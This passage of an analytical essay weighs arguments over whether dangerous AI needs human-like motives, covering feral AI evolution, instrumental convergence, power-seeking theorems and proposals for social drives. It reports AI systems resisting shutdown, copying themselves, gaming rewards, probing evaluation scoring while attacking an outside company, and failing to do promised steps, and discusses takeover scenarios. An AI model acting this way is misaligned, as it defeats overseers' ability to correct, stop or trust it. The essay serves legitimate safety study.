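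Agents might begin to evolve without anyone retraining a large model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing a system for five properties:

1. It can create new copies or instances of itself without human help.
2. Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
3. Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
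4. Rewards, popularity or success at avoiding removal determine which versions continue.
5. It has access to the outside world, for example through web browsers or cloud computers.

Natural selection among AIs could plausibly start with their memories. If many agents share a store of notes, a note that leads agents to copy it will spread, whether or not it is useful to anyone. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* predicts that such cultural processes will explain much of AI motivation once agents are stable enough over long periods, though current agents tend to accumulate errors and lose track of what they are doing.

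Efforts to destroy a feral AI population could make it harder to destroy, just as antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes this danger and reports the researchers' conclusion that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and complete. That standard would be hard to meet now that anyone can download and modify open models. Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which neither side wins permanently.

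Boudry thinks feral AI would need thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to develop a survival drive. Belyaev's fox experiment suggests that it could happen much faster if the population already varied. Some of his foxes were tamer than others from the start, and breeders produced a friendly line and a hostile line from similar stock within decades. AI agents already differ widely in how often they show self-preservation in tests, although much of the difference depends on the task. If some of the difference passed from copy to copy, selection would only have to make an existing tendency more common.

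Past selection for helpfulness could also slow the change. Another reader of Boudry's pointed out that feral dogs do not turn back into wolves. They still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because generations of breeding limit what their descendants become. AI that escaped after years of such selection might likewise stay fairly docile for a while. How long would depend on how strongly its new environment rewarded resistance and how faithfully its copies preserved their training.

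AI would have a wild selective history if a population of agents kept itself running without human help, passed changes to its copies, and became harder to remove from one generation to the next. Premise 3 would then be false in the sense its defenders need. One escaped agent, or even a thousand identical copies, would not be enough. Until such a population exists, the premise's defenders can fairly say that AI's selective history is mostly breeding. But they cannot infer that AI will lack unwanted motives, because breeders can select for the wrong thing and rewards can strengthen motives that nobody intended.

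## Whether a dangerous AI needs human-like motives

According to premise 5, an AI could cause a catastrophe by its own conduct only if it had human-like motives. A single plausible route to catastrophe without such motives would refute the premise as worded. It would not show that a catastrophe is likely, because the likelihood also depends on what goals AI systems acquire and what they do to reach them.

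Some kinds of harm don't require human-like motives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. People might die, but engineers could switch the system off and repair it. Killing or permanently disempowering most of humanity would be far harder because people would fight back, and an AI would probably have to gain and keep power despite that. Premise 5 therefore depends mainly on whether an AI could seek power without ambition, rivalry or a fear of death.

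### Means that serve many ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. He expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have several "drives", such as a drive towards self-improvement, "unless explicitly counteracted". These drives come from working out how to reach a goal, unlike a biological drive such as thirst, which makes an antelope look for water whatever else it is doing.

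The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the line "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to explain why a robot would have reason to preserve itself.

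Russell's robot does not have to fear death to have a reason to stay switched on. It has that reason only until the coffee is delivered, and if destroying itself would get the coffee there, the same reasoning would favour doing so. A person with an ordinary survival drive would abandon the delivery to save themselves.

Bostrom also defended the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Zador and LeCun hold much the same view and conclude that designers can choose harmless goals. Bostrom concludes instead that intelligence will not give an AI decent goals, and that an AI may have reasons to seek power even if its goal looks harmless. Like LeCun, Bostrom warns people against attributing human motives to AI. He uses the orthogonality thesis to make that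 warning, as Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence*.

Chess programs show how instrumental goals arise and what limits them. AlphaZero protects its queen, although nobody taught it to value queens, because having a queen gives a player more ways to win, whatever the plan. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry observes that no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate, even though "you can't checkmate if you're unplugged". He attributes this to the narrowness of the program's goal. A simpler explanation is that the program represents the board and the pieces but not the power cable, so it cannot foresee being unplugged. An agent that represents the computer it runs on, and people's ability to turn that computer off, could take this into account in its plans.

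### Carlsmith's reply to the argument from history

Carlsmith responds to Zador, LeCun and Pinker that some versions of their argument do not address instrumental convergence. People who worry about AI reason that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so an AI with problematic objectives will by default have an incentive to seek it. This reasoning does not extrapolate from human power-seeking or depend on the AI's ancestry, so showing that AI never evolved ambition does not refute it.

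Carlsmith takes a second version of the objection more seriously. Natural selection often favoured power-seeking, and nobody was trying to prevent it. AI developers can try, and it may be fairly easy to train systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. This objection has a good chance of being right, but it is a prediction about training methods, and human evolutionary history does little to support it. Carlsmith also notes that some training resembles evolution, for example when many agents compete in a large simulated environment.

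Carlsmith limits his own claim to AI systems that plan using a model of the world and have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that the model is accurate enough to show what they could gain from power over people. Even such a system might never consider seizing power, because training had taught it to avoid such plans, much as most people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but "a delicate dance", since the system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it was well placed to notice.

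Pinker cites women as proof that highly intelligent beings don't have to be conquerors. Carlsmith replies to objections of this kind that how much power people seek depends on their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is so unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Accepting the cheque in Carlsmith's example, however, harms nobody else. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that he could use the money from a bank robbery, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. So although Carlsmith's example shows that people with very different aims will take power when doing so requires little sacrifice, Thorstad's shows that whether they will hurt others to get it depends on what else they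 care about.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to address the dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021. They cite Zador and LeCun among those who attribute fears of power-seeking AI to anthropomorphism, or seeing human traits in non-human things. They study idealised agents that move between a finite number of states and always choose the best actions for their reward function, which here gives each state a number. They ask which actions would be best under most reward functions.

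In a simple example, an agent can shut down or go on to one of three other end states, and it stays wherever it ends up. Each of the four states gets a reward drawn independently at random from between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the state with the highest reward. All four are equally likely to have it, so shutdown is best 25% of the time and carrying on is best 75% of the time. The agent usually carries on because shutdown is only one of four possible favourites, not because it dislikes shutdown. With k other end states, shutdown is best with probability 1/(k+1).

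Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given position. In the example, an agent that has shut down gets an average reward of 0.5, while one that has carried on, and can still pick the best of the three other states, averages 0.75. Carrying on therefore gives the agent more power by this definition.

The result does not depend on drawing rewards evenly from between 0 and 1. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest in only six. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements like these to define what holds for "most" reward functions, and they prove general theorems for environments with the right symmetries. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, the game ends if a ghost catches the player, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most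 reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including many unrelated to the game's score.

Real developers do not draw rewards at random. Suppose that training adds a bonus b, between 0 and 1, to the reward for shutdown. If shutdown's random reward u is above 1 − b, which happens with probability b, its total exceeds 1 and nothing can beat it. Otherwise, all k other rewards have to fall below u + b, which happens with probability (u + b)^k. Adding up both cases gives

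P(shutdown is best) = b + ∫₀^(1−b) (u + b)^k du = b + (1 − b^(k+1))/(k+1)

With three other end states and a bonus of 0.5, the probability is about 73%. The table gives some other cases.

| Other end states (k) | No bonus | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 73% | 99% |
| 9 | 10% | 60% | 97% |
| 99 | 1% | 51% | 91% |

More alternatives make shutdown less likely to be best, but the probability never falls below b. Training that rewards finishing tasks may instead penalize shutdown in effect, because shutdown prevents the agent from finishing. With three other end states, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the probability that shutdown is best from 25% to about 1.6%. The goals that training makes likely therefore matter much more than the number of options.

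Turner and colleagues recognise this limitation. They write that designers "usually try to specify a good reward function", but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. Their theorems also cover only optimal behaviour, and they point out that even superhuman trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to such systems, but the theorems do not prove this.

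### From random goals to trained goals

Thorstad argues that the goals an agent might have had are a poor guide to what it will do. Someone who sees an old lady waiting to cross the road could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most possible rankings of those four options put a crime first, but adding more crimes to the list does not make a decent person more dangerous. The person's upbringing made some values far more likely than others, and Thorstad thinks reasonably good training could do the same for an AI.

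Thorstad also uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three other end states, an agent with random rewards will enter Dreamland 75% of the time. By the same reasoning that predicts resistance to shutdown, most agents would now put themselves out of action. A defender could reply that any sensible agent would value all nine states about equally because they are so similar. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but points out that it gives up the method of counting states, which was supposed to show that agents will avoid shutdown.

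Dreamland is a good reason not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but it weakens Russell's point about the coffee much less. A robot that wants to deliver coffee cannot do so from Dreamland, however many possible states there are in it. The robot's incentive to stay active comes from having something to do in the world, and counting states represents that incentive only roughly.

The remaining disagreement is about which goals AI systems will learn. Carlsmith describes an AI that developers trained to complete a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks such failures are weak evidence about modern AI, because they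 come from very simple systems and none is remotely bad enough to lead to a catastrophe.

Thorstad adds that language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no, explaining that it would not want to cause unnecessary harm. Carlsmith also expects advanced AI to understand what people want, perhaps very accurately, but he thinks the difficulty is getting it to pursue those things for their own sake. Chatbots' statements about what they would do are also a poor guide to what agents do. In the SurvAIval tests, agents often promised to take a step and then never took it.

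Other researchers have tried to extend the theorems to trained systems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), moves from optimal behaviour to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered all the goals that would fit an agent's behaviour in training, and argued that an agent that learns one of them is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it also reports Turner's argument that trained systems do not necessarily try to maximise reward, and it treats as an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a cost.

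To prevent this problem, Boudry proposes that developers give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and that new instructions always override. Developers might also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. In the worked example, this rule would make shutdown the best choice in every case, because any state the agent reached by resisting would be worth nothing. But developers can penalise only the resistance they detect, which raises the same problem as adjusting a model until it passes their evaluations.

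Carlsmith also sees promise in short-term goals. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little reason to gather resources that will be useful next year. A very capable system might still do a lot of damage in an hour. But if developers can reliably give AIs short-term goals, there is much less reason to expect an AI to seek power.

### When power is worth the cost

Gallow argues that power being useful to an agent does not mean the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he will not try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to invent advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments that an agent will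 pursue power need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

To test the thesis more formally, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires come at random from the space of all possible desires. He proves that, for any two complete plans, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. He does find some bias towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the importance of the second, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.)

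Gallow's result about pairs of plans is consistent with the worked example. If the agent compares shutdown with any one of the other end states, each is equally likely to be better. But three of the four plans begin with carrying on, so carrying on is the best first step 75% of the time. Gallow finds the same effect in a game that offers Sia a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. She takes the first day's prize in only one plan, so she will probably wait.

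However, a bias towards having more choices can favour risking death. In another of Gallow's cases, an artificial one, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. More plans therefore begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, random desires will usually lead her to play. Gallow also doubts that the bias would favour exterminating people, because other agents keep creating situations that require decisions, and a world without people might present Sia with fewer of them.

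He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither. Even if an AI with random desires were slightly more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, extermination could still be very unlikely.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis than Gallow does. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more, then the first position is at least as good for every goal and better for some. Survival roughly fits this description, because an agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to much the same outcome as its destruction. Free information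 fits too, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power fit less exactly, since they help with most goals but perhaps not all.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that in such cases no ranking by power can always predict which option an agent with unknown goals will prefer. His proof works even with three outcomes and a choice between two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two with a 50% chance each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, which leaves the others at 20% each. An agent that finds two of the outcomes perfect and the third worthless prefers the first position, because it guarantees a perfect outcome. An agent that finds only one outcome perfect and the others worthless prefers the second, which gives it a 60% chance of success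 instead of 50%. Which position is more powerful depends on the agent's goals, so an observer has to know something about those goals to predict what the agent will do.

### What agents do in practice

Heylighen thinks the debate assumes a calculation that no machine could carry out. To maximise a goal in the real world, an agent would have to work out how a vast number of interacting factors affect that goal. These factors can combine in more ways than any physically possible computer could evaluate. He connects this to the frame problem, the old AI problem of how a machine can tell which facts matter to a decision. He concludes that no machine could pursue one arbitrary goal with unlimited cunning, and that instrumental convergence therefore fails.

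Instrumental reasoning doesn't require an agent to evaluate every possible outcome, which he rightly says no agent can do. Russell's robot only has to notice that it cannot deliver coffee while switched off. AlphaZero learned to guard its queen without examining every possible chess game. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have to ignore an enormous number of irrelevant facts and choose intermediate steps toward the goal, so the frame problem plainly does not stop them from planning, though it may limit how well they plan.

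Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb human values from text. But the models that became malicious after training on insecure code had also learned from human text. Learning from people makes some goals more likely than others, but a capable model can still have bad goals.

One of the clearest examples of instrumental behaviour comes from a system that did not learn from human writing. As Carlsmith describes, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders began taking the ramp first and locking it inside the room. They had no direct use for the ramp, but took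 control of it because the seekers could use it.

The hiders had no evolved drive to own property, and nobody rewarded them for touching the ramps. Boudry could reply that the repeated competition between the teams resembled natural selection, and Carlsmith also sees a resemblance between natural selection and this kind of training. Carlsmith also doubts how much the agents were planning, and he thinks the researchers probably built the game to see whether tool use would appear. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to control resources when they are rewarded for something else, but not how often that would happen in a system whose developers were trying to prevent it.

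Like Marks and colleagues, Salib and Goldstein (2025) warn in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that training from rewards could make language models less human-like. They compare rewarding models for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics with the way AlphaZero learned.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) investigated this possibility by comparing models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human ratings. The first group pursued instrumental goals more often. In some cases, a model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself. These results fit Salib and Goldstein's warning, but the models differed in more than their training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

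The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence that instrumental goals can cause real harm. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that the main motive of OpenAI's agents seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked. This looks like an instrumental goal, because knowing the scoring rules helps an agent get a high score on almost any test, and it doesn't require rivalry or a fear of death. LeCun's comment that the agents were doing what people had asked may be roughly right about their motive. But the agents attacked an outside company in the process, so a lack of human-like ambition did not make them safe. Their apparent aim was also narrow, and very different from wanting lasting control over people.

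### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get more money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

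The theorems do not prove the third claim. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, leads an agent to disempower anyone else. An agent could increase its power in that sense by learning a language or charging its battery. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about people in other countries.

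Bostrom has a well-known example in which even a modest goal leads to unlimited ambition. As Salib and Goldstein retell it, an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps checking and eventually turns the whole solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. This AI always has something to gain from more resources, however little, and it cares about nothing that it destroys to get them. Both features come from its final goal. Instrumental reasoning explains why an agent with such a goal would want the solar system, but not why anyone should expect an AI to have that goal.

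Premise 5 is false as worded, because an AI could have a goal of this kind without human-like motives. If it understood its situation and could overpower people, it could disempower them without hating them or enjoying power, much as planned aggression in humans does not require anger. How likely this is depends on whether training produces lasting goals that leave little room for anything else. Convergence by itself supports the weaker expectation that agents with unfinished work will have some incentive to keep their options open. Gemini 2.5 Pro's willingness to shut down once its maths task was finished fits that expectation better than it fits a general desire for power.

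Whether an AI would seek power depends on its opportunities as well as its goals. Tarsney points out that the ability to bring about any outcome at will is at least as good as any other position, whatever an agent wants. His doubts about ranking options by power therefore matter less if an AI has a good chance of gaining something close to absolute power. Such power would tempt agents with most goals, unless seizing it required great sacrifices or they already expected to do nearly as well without it. In a world of many agents with similar abilities, nobody could hope for absolute power, and trying to gain more power would usually be risky. Convergence would then be much less useful for predicting what an AI would do.

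Gallow objects to the common assumption that gaining power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence. He argues that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This objection works well when the downside is harm to people, since an AI might care a great deal about that. It works less well for the risk of failure, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed. Developers and governments can influence that risk even if they don't know what an AI wants. An AI with badly chosen goals would have less reason to attempt a takeover if people and other systems were strong enough to defeat it.

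## What it would mean for an AI to lack human social motives

People refrain from taking what they want by force partly because they fear losing and partly out of sympathy, shame and respect for norms. If the argument from history is right, an AI would lack these social restraints along with rivalry.

A system can lack a conscience without doing harm, as a pocket calculator does. The lack matters when an agent could reach its goals more easily by hurting someone, and instrumental convergence suggests that a capable agent might often be in that position. The argument from missing restraints is therefore about what would stop an AI from doing harm, not how often it would have a reason to.

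### Sympathy and approval as rewards

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has worked out how such restraints might arise in the human brain. *Social drives 1* (2025) treats the brain as a reinforcement learner whose reward function marks dozens of things as good, such as eating when hungry, or bad, such as being in pain. Whatever a person was thinking about just before a reward comes to seem desirable for its own sake, and the desire fades if that thing stops predicting rewards.

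Byrnes proposes that some of these rewards depend on other people's feelings. Which reward someone gets depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about them |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or idol** | Sympathy Reward: the friend's pleasure feels good and the friend's suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: the friend's good opinion feels good and the friend's disapproval feels bad |
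| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: the enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

Genes can build a brain that finds the sight of a big spider unpleasant, but they cannot build a detector for a spider that has crawled behind the sofa. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes concludes that the brain generalises before it issues the reward, so the thought of a nearby spider feels bad too. In the same way, imagining a friend's approval is rewarding.

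Byrnes uses this to explain how enjoying a smile leads to following norms. A boy whose friends admire honesty feels good when he tells the truth, even when they aren't there, because he imagines what they would think. He comes to take pride in being honest and to look down on liars. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes adds that pride also supports long-term plans. Someone saving up for a car usually enjoys being a person who saves, so they feel rewarded well before they get the car.

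Approval Reward also makes people seek credit, avoid blame and compete for status. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to have the cooperative social motives without the competitive ones. Leaving out the two rewards for treating people as enemies would remove spite but not the wish for admiration.

The neural circuit that Byrnes proposes for human social motives is his own hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he traced social instincts to the part of the brain that houses innate drives, and he suspects a few groups of cells centred on the hypothalamus. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* cites rodent studies in which hypothalamic neurons control innate social reactions. Those studies make such a circuit plausible in humans, but nobody has identified one. Byrnes is also still revising the theory. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier post, *Valence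 & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

Other researchers support the broader idea that approval works as a reward. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history by acting as reinforcement and punishment. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology describes pride as a system that evolved to make people do things others will value them for. But *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival view, that people have psychological mechanisms dedicated to learning, obeying and enforcing norms. If that view is right, an AI with Approval Reward alone might enjoy praise without caring much about rules.

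### Why ordinary training might leave them out

Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following rules, and to deceive people when deception works better. The human brain's reward function, by contrast, responds to thoughts as well as behaviour, so a child may feel ashamed just from imagining cheating. Reward functions in AI research almost never work this way, so Byrnes does not expect them to produce pride or sincere respect for norms.

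The difference also affects how an agent regards its own goals. An agent that wants to cure cancer and has no Approval Reward has a reason to keep wanting it, because it will cure less cancer if it loses interest. People are often happy for their goals to change. Byrnes thinks this is because they mostly want to have whatever desires their friends and idols would admire. Such a person can welcome correction, whereas the cancer-curing agent would see it as an obstacle.

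Byrnes then considers three kinds of advanced AI, starting with language models. These behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned to imitate people who have it. Pessimists call this behaviour fake or brittle and expect it to break down as models become more capable. Byrnes does not take a side, since he doubts that language models will lead to AI with general human-level ability. His doubt is a weak reason to neglect language models, because agents built on them already do long and difficult work.

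The second kind learns mainly by reinforcement, without imitating people. Byrnes expects advanced AI to be this kind and lists LeCun among those who agree. Such an AI would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. If LeCun is right about where AI is heading, future systems will be less likely to pick up human decency from text.

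The third kind is the ideal utility maximiser, a theoretical agent that always chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences about the world. Under the usual assumptions, Byrnes sees no way to give such an agent Approval Reward and have it work anything like it does in humans.

He bases his prediction about the robot on reasoning about rewards and reports no experiment that tests it. The experiments on Claude give some reason for hope, at least about language models. Adding ethical reasoning to the training examples reduced misconduct much more than examples of good behaviour alone, which would be surprising if the model had learned only to look good when watched. But that model had already learned from human writing, so the result is weak evidence about a reinforcement learner that hasn't.

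### Copying the rewards into machines

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what would happen if programmers gave Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward to a powerful AI that learns somewhat like a brain. He would leave out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for picking fights.

Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. An AI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might strap everyone to tables and connect them to heroin drips. In humans, Byrnes thinks, Approval Reward counteracts this tendency by making people proud of respecting what others want. He worries about three ways in which the combination could fail in a machine:

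- **The AI might care about the wrong things.** Human brains seem to recognise other people from cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. An AI might fail to count people, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Sympathy can also defeat itself. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to watch, people sometimes look away, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy.
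- **Approval might lose its hold on a very powerful AI.** When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. A superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody could possibly detect. On the other hand, people also try to live up to Jesus or even a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them. Byrnes concludes that pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions.
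- **The desire for an outcome might gradually overcome respect for norms.** An AI that wanted universal bliss but also respected social norms might slowly change the norms until people accepted the heroin drips. Byrnes thinks some balance between the two rewards would prevent this, but he does not know what it is.

The program would also need to recognise human emotions, which is difficult in practice. Programmers might let it watch videos until it formed concepts of emotions, then find and label those concepts inside it. If they kept updating the labels, the program could eventually reach situations where the labels no longer matched what the programmers meant, but if they stopped, the labels could lose their meaning as the program's understanding changed.

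Rewarding an AI with human approval could also teach it to seem honest without being honest, since Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn. He would rather start with an AI that hates being confused and loves to understand things. It might then admire people who seek the truth and take pride in seeking it too, much as someone who loves wine may come to take pride in being a connoisseur. He writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every other plan he can think of seems worse.

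### Whether kindness is an accident of history

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity. *Human Values Are Contingent*, one of the book's online supplements, explains why they do not expect such an AI to be kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with the way people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Our ancestors needed to predict whether the individuals around them were friends or likely traitors. Brains are complicated, but each ancestor had one that resembled the others and could use it as a template, imagining what it was like to be someone else. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this imagining was never fully separated from a person's own feelings, so imagining another's pain came to hurt a little. An AI in training can't use this shortcut because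 it starts without a body or brain like ours, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

Human morality also depends on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that God made all human beings helped end most slavery, and that a different history might not have produced the same moral progress. They therefore reject the idea of raising an AI like a child. The effects of human culture depend on human brains, as the Kelloggs' experience with Gua also suggests, so the same culture might affect another kind of mind quite differently.

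*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another supplement, argues against the hope that intelligence itself brings human feelings. Curiosity makes people investigate things that may be useful. An AI could instead estimate how useful information is likely to be and look for it without enjoying the search. It would have no more reason to acquire a love of discovery than a driver has to take a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. Yudkowsky and Soares extend this reasoning to friendship and honour.

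Others share much of LeCun and Pinker's view of where human motives come from, but conclude that a mind without our social and evolutionary history would have no reason to spare us.

Their account of the wince is a guess, as they acknowledge. Some chimpanzees are willing to help strangers, which suggests that kindness does not depend on every detail of human history. A bigger problem for the account is that language models learn about human feelings from people's own descriptions, so they do not have to discover them from the outside, as the account suggests. A model may still understand sympathy without being moved by it, so learning from these descriptions makes kindness easier to train but does not guarantee it.

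Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI needs no human emotions, because machines can do a human job without human parts. Robot arms, for example, work without blood. But the comparison also suggests that something other than sympathy could function as a conscience.

### Refusal without sympathy

Carlsmith develops that possibility in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts that AI systems may well have strange motives. If people planned to let an AI reshape the whole future according to its own values, even small flaws in those values could be disastrous. He thinks developers should aim instead for AI that follows instructions and reliably refuses to "go rogue" (for example, to resist shutdown or take over the world).

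He wants the refusal to apply to actions rather than outcomes. An honest person may refuse to tell a lie today even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies next week. Someone trying to minimise their total number of lies would tell today's lie. Similarly, an AI that rejects illegitimate power would not seize control now to prevent a worse seizure later.

Such an AI would not need to think exactly as people do. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI might behave oddly in some far-fetched situation, but that would be catastrophic only if the situation arose and the odd behaviour involved seizing power. He compares this to image-recognition programs, which can misclassify doctored pictures that would not fool a human but still classify most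 new photographs well.

(By "human-like" Carlsmith means built from human concepts. In his sense, an AI obsessed with paperclips would have a human-like motive if it understood "paperclip" as people do. He is not asking whether AI needs sympathy or ambition, but his answer implies that it could be safe without either.)

Carlsmith makes a good case that strange motives alone do not doom us, but the comparison with photographs is too reassuring. Unlike a photograph, which does not look for ways to fool the program, an AI that searches hard for a route to its goal may find a gap in its own prohibitions. If it refuses to lie, it might look for a way to take control without technically lying. Carlsmith acknowledges both this danger and the risk that an AI will fake good behaviour in training. He thinks strange motives make behaviour harder to predict, and he calls relying on superhuman systems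 with such motives extremely dangerous.

### Maternal instincts

Other proposals would deliberately build social motives into AI. Geoffrey Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI companies give their models "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Hinton expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and to gain more control. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks attempts to keep such machines permanently subservient will fail. Fortune reports that he chose mothers as the model because a baby controlling its mother is the only example he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

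The example of a mother and her baby is weaker than it sounds, because a crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and when it goes to the doctor. An AI that cared for humanity in this way might keep people safe while taking most decisions away from them. Carlsmith's essay supports this worry. He thinks the usual arguments for expecting an AI takeover apply even to an AI whose long-term values are perfect, because it would take control to do good.

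Mothers also tend to put their own children first, and an AI company might build a system devoted to its customers and ruthless towards everybody else. Hinton's proposal also faces the difficulty Byrnes describes, because nobody knows what to write in a reward function to produce lasting care for people. Still, a devoted guardian would probably be much less likely than an indifferent AI to kill everyone, so the proposal offers more protection against extinction than against losing control.

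### LeCun's built-in drives

LeCun would give AI assistants hardwired drives to submit. When he announced this, critics on Twitter likened his remarks about human hierarchy to the pseudoscience once used to justify slavery, Dupré reports in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. LeCun replied that the existence of hierarchies does not make any of them natural. That dispute is about people, and for AI it matters more whom the system would submit to, because an AI that obeyed whoever gave it orders would also obey a thief with a stolen password.

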